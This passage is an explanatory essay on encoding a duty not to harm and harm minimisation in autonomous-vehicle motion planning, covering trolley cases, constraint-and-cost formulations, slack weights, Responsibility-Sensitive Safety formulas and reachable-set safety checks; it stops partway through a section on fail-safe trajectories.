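# Combining a duty not to harm with harm minimisation in the decisions of autonomous vehicles

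## The two moral ideas and how a vehicle plans its path

An autonomous vehicle is a car, lorry or bus that software drives, for all or part of a journey, without a person at the controls. The people who write the software must decide in advance how the vehicle will treat everyone near it, including how much room it leaves a cyclist, how fast it passes a school gate, and what it does when it cannot avoid a crash. Two ideas from moral philosophy recur in this work. One is a duty not to harm people, which engineers can write as a rule that the vehicle must not break. The other is keeping total harm as small as possible, which they can write as a quantity for the software to minimise. The two usually agree, since a car that keeps its distance and brakes early satisfies both. When they conflict, a designer who wants both has to decide which takes priority.

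A car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans ten metres ahead. Full braking from that speed takes about twelve metres on a dry road, so a car that brakes in its lane will probably hit the pedestrian. The car could swerve instead, but only towards a cyclist who is otherwise in no danger. For illustration, we can assume that braking has an 80% probability of hitting the pedestrian, that swerving has a 60% probability of hitting the cyclist, and that either collision would cause an injury of severity 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). Expected harm is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury, so it is 0.40 for braking and 0.30 for swerving.

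### Non-maleficence

Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm on others. The term is most familiar from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles, alongside respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. They place the duty to prevent harm under beneficence, the duty to do good. Driving past a stranger's accident without stopping may be wrong because the car fails to help, but it doesn't inflict an injury as running someone over does.

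Philosophers made this distinction well before medicine adopted it. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) sorted ordinary duties, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and helping others, into six groups, and gave "not injuring others" its own group. He granted that anyone who injures a person also fails to do that person good, but he thought the duty not to injure was separate from the duty to help, and stricter. In general, he thought, we may not kill one person to keep another alive. He did not consider the duty absolute, however. He called all these duties "prima facie", meaning that each one counts for or against an act and that a person facing several has to judge which weighs most in the circumstances.

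Philosophers disagree about how much stricter the duty not to harm is than the duty to help. Beauchamp, in *beneficência*, explains that he and Childress reject any fixed ranking of non-maleficence above beneficence, because the harm a person causes may be trivial. For example, an ambulance driver who splashes a pedestrian on the way to a heart attack patient has done nothing seriously wrong. Bernard Gert, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, held that people outside special roles are obliged only to avoid causing harm, and not to help. Most moral philosophers accept both obligations and keep them distinct. Rules against harming are prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially, and they give moral grounds for legal bans. Rules of beneficence require positive action and rarely justify punishing those who do not act.

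The duty not to harm also depends on what counts as inflicting harm. The bioethics chapter *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* defines harming someone as making them worse off than they would have been without your intervention. By this definition, the car clearly harms the cyclist in the street if it swerves. It also harms the pedestrian if it brakes too late, because the pedestrian would not have been injured without the car. The duty therefore applies to both options, and it does not settle the choice until someone states it more exactly.

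### Deontic constraints and harm minimisation

A deontic constraint is a rule that forbids or requires an action even when breaking the rule would bring a better overall result. Some philosophers hold that such constraints have no exceptions, while others would let a person override one to avoid a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling, *Deontological ethics*, 2011). On either view, a constraint differs from a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the familiar kind of constraint holds even where one breach would prevent several breaches of the same kind by other people. For example, a driver bound not to run people down may not run down one person to stop two other drivers from doing the same.

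Harm minimisation means choosing the action with the least total expected harm, whoever suffers it. It is closely related to utilitarianism. John Stuart Mill held that an action is right if it leads to the greatest balance of good consequences or the least balance of bad ones, counted over everyone it affects. Harm minimisation counts only injuries, and how they come about does not affect the total.

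In the street with the vans, harm minimisation favours the swerve because its expected harm is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for braking. A constraint worded "do not steer at a person who is in no danger" rules out the swerve, so the car brakes despite the higher expected harm. The result depends on the wording, since "never hit a person" would count against both options. Philosophers also disagree about whether the swerve would wrong the cyclist at all.

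Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, separates the two ideas more clearly with a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in the way. The passenger will die of their injuries if the car stops, but driving on will kill the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so a count of deaths gives no reason to prefer either option, yet Woollard thinks it is clear that the car should stop. If there were two dying passengers, harm minimisation would favour driving on, but a constraint against running people over would still require the car to stop.

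Woollard is cautious about applying these rules to machines, because constraints on harm were developed for human agents. Lightning breaches no duty when it strikes a walker because it is not a moral agent, and on the traditional view neither is a self-driving car. People treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver, but a self-driving car has no driver. Woollard still argues that some constraint must govern what these cars do to people, though its precise form is unsettled.

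### The trolley cases

Much of the debate about such choices goes back to a thought experiment about a runaway tram. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a tram driver who can only choose between two narrow tracks, killing five workmen on one or a single workman on the other. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled at this idea, even though one person would again die instead of five.

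Foot explained the contrast by distinguishing between inflicting injury and bringing aid. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he faces a conflict between two duties not to injure and should do "the least injury he can". The judge would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a case that this explanation does not fit. The driver has fainted, and a bystander next to the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from the five and onto the one. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's reasoning therefore implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought the bystander may throw it.

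Thomson also described a case in which a trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to shove a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everyone she asked said that this would be wrong. She asked why it differs from the bystander's case, since both involve killing one person rather than letting five die. She also asked why the bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs to five others. Lay people also tend to judge the two trolley cases differently. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study by Hauser and colleagues in which about 90% of participants considered it permissible to flip the switch, but only about 10% considered it acceptable to push the man.

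The car in the street is closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's bystander, because the car itself is the danger. Thomson pointed out that a driver can run over five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing". Staying in the lane is not neutral for a car either, since it means hitting the pedestrian. But the street has one person on each side, rather than five and one as in the tram case, and nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Foot recognised this uncertainty in her own example, noting that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on.

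### From sensors to steering

A vehicle can follow a moral rule only if engineers express it in terms that the driving software computes. They usually divide that software into four steps: perception, prediction, planning and control. (Some newer systems use one trained neural network for several of the steps.)

Perception turns raw signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the surroundings. The software picks out objects, labels each one as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or something else, and estimates its position and speed. This description contains much less than a human driver takes in at a glance. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) illustrate the difference in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* by printing a photograph of a street with parked cars above a laser scan of the same scene. They warn that labels are sometimes wrong and may leave out a person's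 posture or the direction they are facing. Nearly a decade later, Hölzer still reports that systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender, or always count the people present. Children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. When the pedestrian first appears beside the van, the sensors may register only part of a body.

Prediction estimates where each of these objects will be over the next few seconds. The software normally produces several possible futures, such as that the pedestrian may keep walking, freeze or jump back, and gives each a probability. The 80% in the example would depend partly on these probabilities and partly on how hard the car can brake.

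In the third step, the planner compares trajectories. The planner is the software that repeatedly chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it. Two trajectories can follow the same path but have very different consequences, because one reaches the pedestrian at 45 km/h and the other at 20 km/h.

Control turns the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The controller calculates part of each command from a model of how the vehicle responds, then adds a correction based on how far the car has strayed from the plan. The whole chain runs many times a second, so the car carries out only the start of each plan before a newer one replaces it.

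To compare trajectories, the planner needs a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, which the planner tries to make small. Gerdes and Thornton give a simple one for a car that should follow a desired path without jerking the wheel:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here J is the cost. The software checks the trajectory at a series of moments, and e(i) is the car's distance from the desired path at the i-th moment. Because these distances are squared, one error of one metre adds as much to J as four errors of half a metre. δ is the steering angle, and the second sum adds up how much it changes from one moment to the next. The designers choose the weights C₁ and C₂. Raising C₂ makes the car steer more gently but drift a little off its path, while lowering it makes the car follow the path closely and turn the wheel as sharply as it needs to.

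In engineering, a constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its cost. Some constraints are physical, such as the limit on how fast brakes can slow a car. Designers impose others, such as a ban on crossing a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton observe that the same mathematics works for both. The two moral ideas therefore fit naturally into the planner, with a deontic constraint as a condition on trajectories and expected harm as a term in the cost.

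### Why designers consider a combination

Suppose a designer relies on rules alone and gives the car just one, never to hit a person. This works well on nearly every journey. In the street with the vans, however, every trajectory open to the car may end in a collision with the pedestrian or the cyclist. Engineers call such a planning problem infeasible, meaning that no trajectory satisfies all the conditions. Gerdes and Thornton note that each added constraint makes infeasibility more likely, and that the vehicle must still be programmed to do something. The rule alone gives no reason to prefer a slow impact to a fast one.

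A designer who considers only total harm always gets an answer, but it is sometimes disturbing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology notes that a theory that looks only at consequences permits pushing the man off the footbridge. Hölzer retells a road version from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to save them is to send a small autonomous car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Harm minimisation favours sacrificing the passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair judge this impermissible, though they admit that the scenario is "somewhat far-fetched". Gerdes and Thornton cite a simpler example from the researcher Noah Goodall. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, so that rider is penalised for taking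 care.

Gerdes and Thornton conclude that no single ethical framework is enough for a vehicle. A hybrid design instead uses rules to limit the permitted actions and chooses among those that remain by minimising a cost. In the street example, a rule against steering at people who are in no danger excludes the swerve, and the software then uses the cost function to choose the way of braking that is likely to hurt the pedestrian least. If the designer also adds a strict rule against hitting pedestrians, there may be no permitted trajectory left, and the software needs a further instruction about which rule to relax.

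## Rules as constraints and harm as a cost

Before a planner can relax a rule, its designers have to write the rules and the costs into one mathematical problem. In a chapter first published in 2015, Gerdes and Thornton proposed treating consequentialist aims, such as less damage or less delay, as costs and deontic rules as constraints. The designers then have to decide whether each moral consideration should be a cost or a constraint, and what the vehicle should do when it cannot satisfy all the constraints at once.

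### The planner's problem

The path-and-steering cost from the previous section fits into a general form that engineers use for such problems:

minimise J(u) subject to g(u) ≤ 0

Here u stands for all the steering, braking and motor commands over the next few seconds, and J(u) is the cost of the trajectory they produce. The function g(u) is zero or negative when the trajectory keeps a rule and positive when it breaks the rule. For example, if the car must stay at least one metre from a pedestrian, g(u) is one metre minus the smallest distance the car will leave. A trajectory that leaves 1.4 metres gives −0.4 and passes, while one that leaves 0.7 metres gives 0.3 and fails. Engineers call the requirement that g(u) be zero or negative a hard constraint, and a planner usually has many.

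A gain in one term of J can make up for a loss in another. For example, smoother steering can compensate for a slightly larger distance from the path. But no reduction in J can compensate for a positive g, so a hard constraint behaves like a deontic one. Gerdes and Thornton compare the cost side to act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, because the planner works out the best action afresh in every situation.

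### Problems with a single cost function

A designer could leave out the constraints and give collisions a very large cost instead. Several early systems did roughly this. They treated each obstacle as a source of hazard, like an electric charge that repels the car, and steered along the path with the least hazard.

Gerdes and Thornton think that a single cost function cannot capture all of a vehicle's ethics, partly because of the information it would need. To minimise damage to everyone, the software would need detailed information about each nearby object and would have to predict the outcome of a collision with it, perhaps from statistics on past crashes. These calculations are of little use when the software cannot identify the objects with confidence. The designers would also have to decide whose injuries matter most. A car that minimises total damage might injure its own passenger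 to spare other people, and its owner would probably object to that. A car that mainly protects its occupants might do little to protect pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle.

Very large weights also cause numerical problems. Suppose a collision is weighted a billion times as heavily as one degree of steering. A one-in-a-million probability of a collision then counts as much as a thousand degrees of steering, so a brief fluctuation in the sensor data can make the car swerve hard. Gerdes and Thornton warn of rapidly changing commands and extreme actions. They compare the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly not believing is so great.

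A single sum can also hide the designers' priorities. Most people would put avoiding a pedestrian ahead of steering smoothly, without considering how much smoothness is worth a collision. A sum sets such an exchange rate even if it gives the collision a million times the cost. A constraint expresses the priority directly, since the car must avoid the collision however sharply it has to steer. Gerdes and Thornton therefore use constraints for collisions and costs for aims that a vehicle may trade against one another.

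### How a moral dilemma becomes an infeasible problem

In the street with the vans, suppose the prediction software forecasts that the pedestrian will stand still. Suppose also that the planner has one constraint against hitting the pedestrian, another against hitting the cyclist, and a third for the physical limit of the brakes.

Each constraint removes some of the conceivable trajectories. The limit on braking removes every trajectory that stops the car in less than about twelve metres. The pedestrian constraint then removes every trajectory that stays in the lane, because even under full braking the car reaches the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. The remaining trajectories all swerve towards the cyclist, so the cyclist constraint removes them. No trajectory is left, and the solver, the program that searches for the best commands, reports that the problem is infeasible.

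This result contains no moral information. It does not show which person the car should avoid, or even that a person is at risk. The cost function cannot help, because it ranks only the trajectories that satisfy the constraints. The solver would give the same result if the car could not get past a parked van without crossing a double yellow line. It can also give this result when there is no real conflict. *Agent-Based Ethical Decision-Making Control Optimization Framework for Self-driving Vehicles* (Yusha'u, 2022) notes that errors in the predicted motion of the car can break constraints, and so makes even the limits on tyre force flexible.

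### Slack and the price of a rule

The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the solver may break at a stated cost. Engineers add a slack variable, s, that records by how much the trajectory breaks the rule:

minimise J(u) + w·s subject to g(u) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

If the car keeps the rule, s is zero and the problem is the same as before. If it passes 0.3 metres too close to the pedestrian, s is 0.3 and the cost rises by 0.3w. Since s can be as large as necessary, the rule can no longer make the problem infeasible. But the car can now break the rule at a cost of w per metre. Gerdes and Thornton give each rule its own slack variable and give more important rules higher weights.

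A rule with slack can act as just another cost if the weight w on breaking it is too low. For example, a car is about to pass a pedestrian at the kerb, and u is the distance in metres that it moves sideways from the centre of its lane. The cost of moving is u², and a rule requires the car to move at least one metre, so g(u) = 1 − u. With a hard constraint, the car moves exactly one metre. With slack, the solver minimises u² + w·s, where s is the shortfall in metres. Moving slightly further adds to the cost at a rate of 2u per metre and reduces the penalty by w per metre, so the car moves out until 2u equals w or until it has moved the full metre. If w is 1, it moves only half a metre, although nothing prevents it from obeying the rule.

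If w is 2 or more, however, the car moves the full metre, and weights of 3 and 3,000 produce the same trajectory. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. Above a certain weight, a soft constraint gives the same result as a hard one whenever the car can obey it. Now suppose a barrier prevents the car from moving more than 0.6 metres. The hard version of the problem has no solution, but the soft version with a weight of 3 moves the car 0.6 metres, which is as close to obeying the rule as it can get. (This works only if the penalty is proportional to s. If the designers use s² instead, the car always stops slightly short, at 0.99 metres for a weight of 99.)

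The best reply to the objection that a soft constraint is not a constraint is that, with a high enough weight, the car never breaks the rule for comfort or speed. It breaks the rule only when it cannot keep it, and a person in the same position would have to break it too. Foot's tram driver, who must injure someone, likewise chooses the least injury. Gerdes and Thornton describe their design in similar terms. Rules govern the vehicle until it reaches a dilemma, and the weights then determine what it does.

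The reply depends on the weight being high enough in every situation, and the threshold varies. If moving sideways cost ten times as much in the example, w would have to be at least 20. Designers cannot test every situation in advance, and raising the weights without limit brings back the numerical trouble. When the car has to break one of several rules, the weights also allow the solver to trade them, so a large breach of a minor rule can outweigh a small breach of a major one. (A strict priority order avoids such trades.)

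Slack also measures the wrong thing for a moral choice. Suppose it is the overlap, in metres, between the car and a person's predicted position. In the street with the vans, full braking might carry the car two metres too far, while swerving might make it overlap the cyclist's position by half a metre. With equal weights, the solver would probably choose the swerve, although neither distance indicates how badly anyone would be hurt.

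### Three rules about collisions

To decide which rules should come first, Gerdes and Thornton start from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. A vehicle could follow this law only if its software had a concept of harm and could tell which actions cause it. Gerdes and Thornton therefore replace harm with collision, and propose three rules in order of priority:

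1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or rule 2.

The main advantage of the rules is that the software only has to sort objects into categories. Gerdes and Thornton thought existing sensors could do this, though with occasional mistakes. The rules also limit the vehicle's responsibility. It must not start a collision, but it need not drive into someone else's accident to save a life. This matches the distinction between non-maleficence and the duty to prevent harm.

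The rules have drawbacks because they ignore severity. Gerdes and Thornton admit that the rules put avoiding a minor injury to a pedestrian ahead of avoiding major property damage, even where the damage would cost society more. Rule 2 treats a scrape in a car park the same as a fatal head-on crash. A car could also obey all three rules while forcing two other vehicles to collide. Gerdes and Thornton suggest closing this gap with further constraints and communication between vehicles. They argue that unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept some worse outcomes in return for vehicles that clearly put human life first.

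In the street with the vans, hitting either the pedestrian or the cyclist breaks the same rule, so the choice depends on the slack and the rest of the cost function. If the choice is between a pedestrian and a parked car, the rules imply that the vehicle should hit the parked car.

### Traffic law and the blocked lane

A fourth rule could require the vehicle to obey traffic law unless doing so would cause a collision. Gerdes and Thornton considered such a rule but preferred to treat traffic law as a cost, because that is how people seem to treat it. Drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed speed limits, and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van. When Google's self-driving cars waited at junctions for other drivers to stop completely, they struggled to get across. Google had also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer. Gerdes and Thornton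 found the idea of a robot that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling", but they feared that the public would not accept vehicles that held up traffic.

Their main example is a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle blocking its lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left in the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. Gerdes and Thornton simulated several versions of this situation:

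- **Hard lane boundaries.** The car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. It has obeyed the law and avoided a collision, but its passengers are stuck, and the road now has a longer obstruction for everyone behind.
- **Soft boundaries in a passing zone.** Crossing the centre line has a low cost, so the car passes on the left. The constraint against hitting other vehicles still applies, so it crosses only if no traffic is coming.
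- **Soft boundaries where passing is unsafe.** If the car cannot see far enough ahead, the cost of crossing the centre line stays high. The car can use the shoulder instead, either at speed or only after it has stopped and found no other way forward.

Stopping can be dangerous even when it seems cautious. An article in The Atlantic describes an automated car that stops for a small branch instead of crossing a double yellow line, causing a crash with the human drivers behind it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that such everyday conflicts have had less attention than fatal dilemmas.

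### From simulation to a test vehicle

The Stanford group also tested the blocked-lane case on a real vehicle. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) presented the approach in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments in which an autonomous vehicle drove along an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. Its steering used model predictive control, which optimises a short future trajectory, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The design balanced path tracking, obstacle avoidance and obedience to traffic law.

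A Stanford video, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars*, describes three ways a car could respond to an obstacle. If the engineers make the double yellow line a strict constraint, the car stops. If they minimise how far it crosses the line, it passes very close to the obstacle, which is uncomfortable for the passenger. If they let it move further into the oncoming lane, it leaves more room. The engineers choose among these behaviours by adjusting the constraints and costs. The experiments show that a real car can run this kind of controller, but they did not involve a choice between injuring one person and injuring another.

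Deontology and consequentialism can help designers decide which aims to treat as constraints and which as costs, but they do not set the weights of the costs. Thornton looked to virtue ethics, which starts from good character, for guidance on the weights. Gerdes and Thornton had suggested that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, while an ambulance might stay farther from pedestrians, reflecting a doctor's promise to do no harm.

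In a thesis, Yusha'u describes a similar controller in detail and tests it in simulation. The software divides the road ahead into corridors, which Yusha'u calls "tubes". They run to the left of the obstacle, to its right and along the lane. The software finds the best trajectory in each corridor and picks the one with the lowest value of the cost function. Obstacles and road boundaries have separate slack variables, and the weights below produce three different behaviours.

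| Weight on | Pass on the left | Pass on the right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired path | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Error in heading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Abrupt steering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaking the obstacle constraint | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Crossing the centre line | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Entering the shoulder | 150 | 10 | 150 |

The only difference between the first two columns is that the weights on the two road boundaries are swapped, and the car passes on the opposite side. Yusha'u presents the third column as traffic law acting as a firm rule. But the weight on leaving the desired path also rises, from 0.7 to 10, which may be part of the reason the car stops.

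The table also shows how a ranking by weights can fail. The controller adds up the slack at every moment of the planned trajectory, so a long enough breach of traffic law can add a larger penalty than a brief breach of the obstacle constraint, even though the obstacle constraint has the higher weight. With the weights in the third column, being one metre over the centre line for four moments adds a penalty of 600, while breaking the obstacle constraint by one metre for a single moment adds 500.

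### Later controllers

Some later designs changed what happens when the problem is infeasible. Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses model predictive control with a cost function that covers only path tracking, speed and steering. Constraints with no slack require the car to stay on the road and avoid every other road user, and they treat all people alike, whatever their age or gender. If no trajectory satisfies these constraints, the car brakes as hard as it can and holds its course. Németh accepts that this may end in a collision, but argues that predictable motion gives other people a chance to protect themselves.

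In the street with the vans, Németh's car would brake while heading towards the pedestrian and would not steer towards the cyclist. Because the rules are constraints rather than weighted penalties, the designer does not have to choose weights for them. The drawback is that the car is not allowed to drive onto the pavement to avoid a collision, even when the pavement is empty. Németh defends this restriction by citing uncertainty in the car's measurements, but the control method assumes that measurements have no errors. The design has only been tested in simulation, so it offers no evidence of how often real sensor errors would trigger the emergency braking.

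Another design does include injury in the cost. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a steering system that estimates the outcomes of possible collisions and looks for the path with the lowest cost to society. Its developers compared deontological and utilitarian versions in simulations with different speeds and numbers of pedestrians and occupants, and found the utilitarian version promising. That result is weak evidence for utilitarian control in general, because a system designed to find the lowest social cost already suits a utilitarian rule. *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation* instead gives the user a setting that affects safety and comfort during overtaking. The setting worked as intended in simulation, but it also lets a passenger influence risks to other road users.

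Gerdes later changed his view of traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, rejects the idea that the traffic code is only one consideration to balance against others. Under its principles, a vehicle may break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful action would do so and following the rule would lead to greater harm. The vehicle must also not breach its duty of care to anyone else. Saving time does not justify breaking a rule, even one that human drivers routinely break.

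Whether a vehicle may leave a blocked lane depends on the wording of the law. Some traffic codes forbid crossing into the oncoming lane except to avoid an obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would let a vehicle count a double-parked car as an obstruction and pass it when it is reasonably safe to do so. If the law has no such exception, the vehicle has to wait, and its developers should ask the regulators to change the rule.

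## Writing "do not harm" as a rule a vehicle can check

Gerdes and Thornton's rules forbid collisions, but "do not collide" can mean several things. The strictest reading is that the vehicle must never be in a collision. A weaker reading is that it must never cause one. The rule could also mean that the vehicle must never take less care than it owes other people, whether or not a collision follows. This last reading is close to the legal duty of care.

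Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when a van runs into it from behind. The car has broken the strictest rule, which forbids being in a collision, but not a rule against causing one. The van caused the collision, but its driver may still have taken proper care. D'Amato and colleagues explain that Florida courts presume the rear driver to be negligent, but that a mechanical failure of the rear vehicle rebuts the presumption. A van driver who follows much too closely fails in the duty of care even if the van stops in time. Someone might also say that the waiting car took too little care if it could detect the van coming and had an empty lane to move into.

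No vehicle can keep the strictest rule while driving in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. Whatever it does, one of them could still hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) rejects the strictest rule for the same reason and describes a substitute from robotics called passive safety, which requires only that the machine be at rest when a collision occurs. This rule is easy to check, but a car could satisfy it by stopping suddenly in front of a lorry that has no room to brake.

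### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, called their alternative Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a vehicle must never cause an accident and must be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way. A driver should also take care where the view is poor, and avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another.

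"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes rules that can be proved safe, because road testing would take too long. It estimates that human driving in the United States leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and assumes that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Gathering enough evidence for that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software.

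The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

- d is the smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
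- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car may apply during that delay.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the delay.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car is still speeding up and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

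Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.33 metres during the response time and reaches 15.4 m/s. It then needs 29.65 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 12.08 metres. The safe gap is therefore 7.33 + 29.65 − 12.08, or about 25 metres. Much of this gap comes from the difference between the two braking values. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², about 10 metres would be enough.

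Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not start moving. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

A similar formula sets a safe distance sideways. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For instance, cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. RSS allows some manoeuvres that affect others. A car may change lanes into a gap even if the car behind then has to ease off, because a car that waited for a gap large enough to affect nobody would hold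 up traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars will collide on a multi-lane road if all of them always give the proper response. The proof considers any pair of cars over time. The two cars must come too close before they can collide, and at that moment the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The pair then either returns to a safe distance or stops, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise rule, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

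The proof is also relevant to infeasible planning problems. The car works out its proper response to each other vehicle separately, and each response sets an upper limit on its acceleration. Keeping to the lowest limit satisfies all the others, so the rules do not contradict one another. This depends on how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worded the rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

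The guarantee depends on certain assumptions, most obviously the value of b_max. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs another 1.3 metres, and a car that kept exactly the required gap might hit it. The rear car's software has no reliable information about the front car's brakes. A designer could cover every value by assuming the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then grow to 37 metres at 50 km/h, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. That choice is partly a moral one, because it determines how much danger from other drivers a vehicle may ignore.

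The proof also covers only the vehicle's decisions. Dagan (2019), then a vice president at Mobileye, attached the condition that everything else relevant to the vehicle works properly. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can apply every formula correctly and still hit them.

### Reachable sets

RSS gives the vehicle a distance to keep from each road user. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead compute everywhere other road users could soon be, and keep the vehicle out of those places. Their goal is "legal safety", which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

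The reachable set of a road user contains every state, such as a position and speed, that the person or vehicle could reach by a given moment. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s, can speed up or slow down by at most 0.6 m/s², and never goes faster than 2 m/s. After one second the pedestrian will be between 1.2 and 1.8 metres further along, a range of 0.6 metres. After two seconds the pedestrian will be between 1.8 and 3.8 metres further along, a range of 2 metres. The planner needs only the area that the person could occupy at each moment, which the Munich researchers call an occupancy set.

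The size of the set depends on which behaviour the designers allow for. Koschi allows for everything that the traffic rules permit, however unlikely. The car must therefore prepare for another driver braking as hard as possible or changing lanes abruptly, but not for someone driving at 120 km/h through a town. Koschi also considers allowing for everything that is physically possible, but a car could then never safely pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, since that vehicle might always cross into its lane. Allowing for only the most likely behaviour would leave the car unprepared for anything unusual. If a road user breaks a rule, the software drops the corresponding assumption about that person and enlarges the set.

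Calculating exactly which positions other road users could reach would take too long in traffic. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software uses simplified models in which cars and pedestrians can move more freely than real ones. The resulting sets of positions are larger than the exact ones, but they still contain every position that a real road user could reach.

Koschi also accounts for people the sensors cannot detect by placing imaginary road users in the hidden areas that matter for safety. In the street with the parked vans, the software would assume that someone might be standing between them. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within ten metres only if it is travelling at about 33 km/h or less. It would therefore have to slow down before reaching the vans, and the dilemma would not arise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require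 care where the view is poor, but they warn that a car that assumes the worst about every hidden spot will drive far too defensively.

### Fail-safe trajectories

A planner that had to avoid every occupancy set for the whole length of its plan would often find no trajectory, because the sets grow so quickly. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by checking only the start of the plan and adding an emergency ending. The software repeats these steps several times a second:

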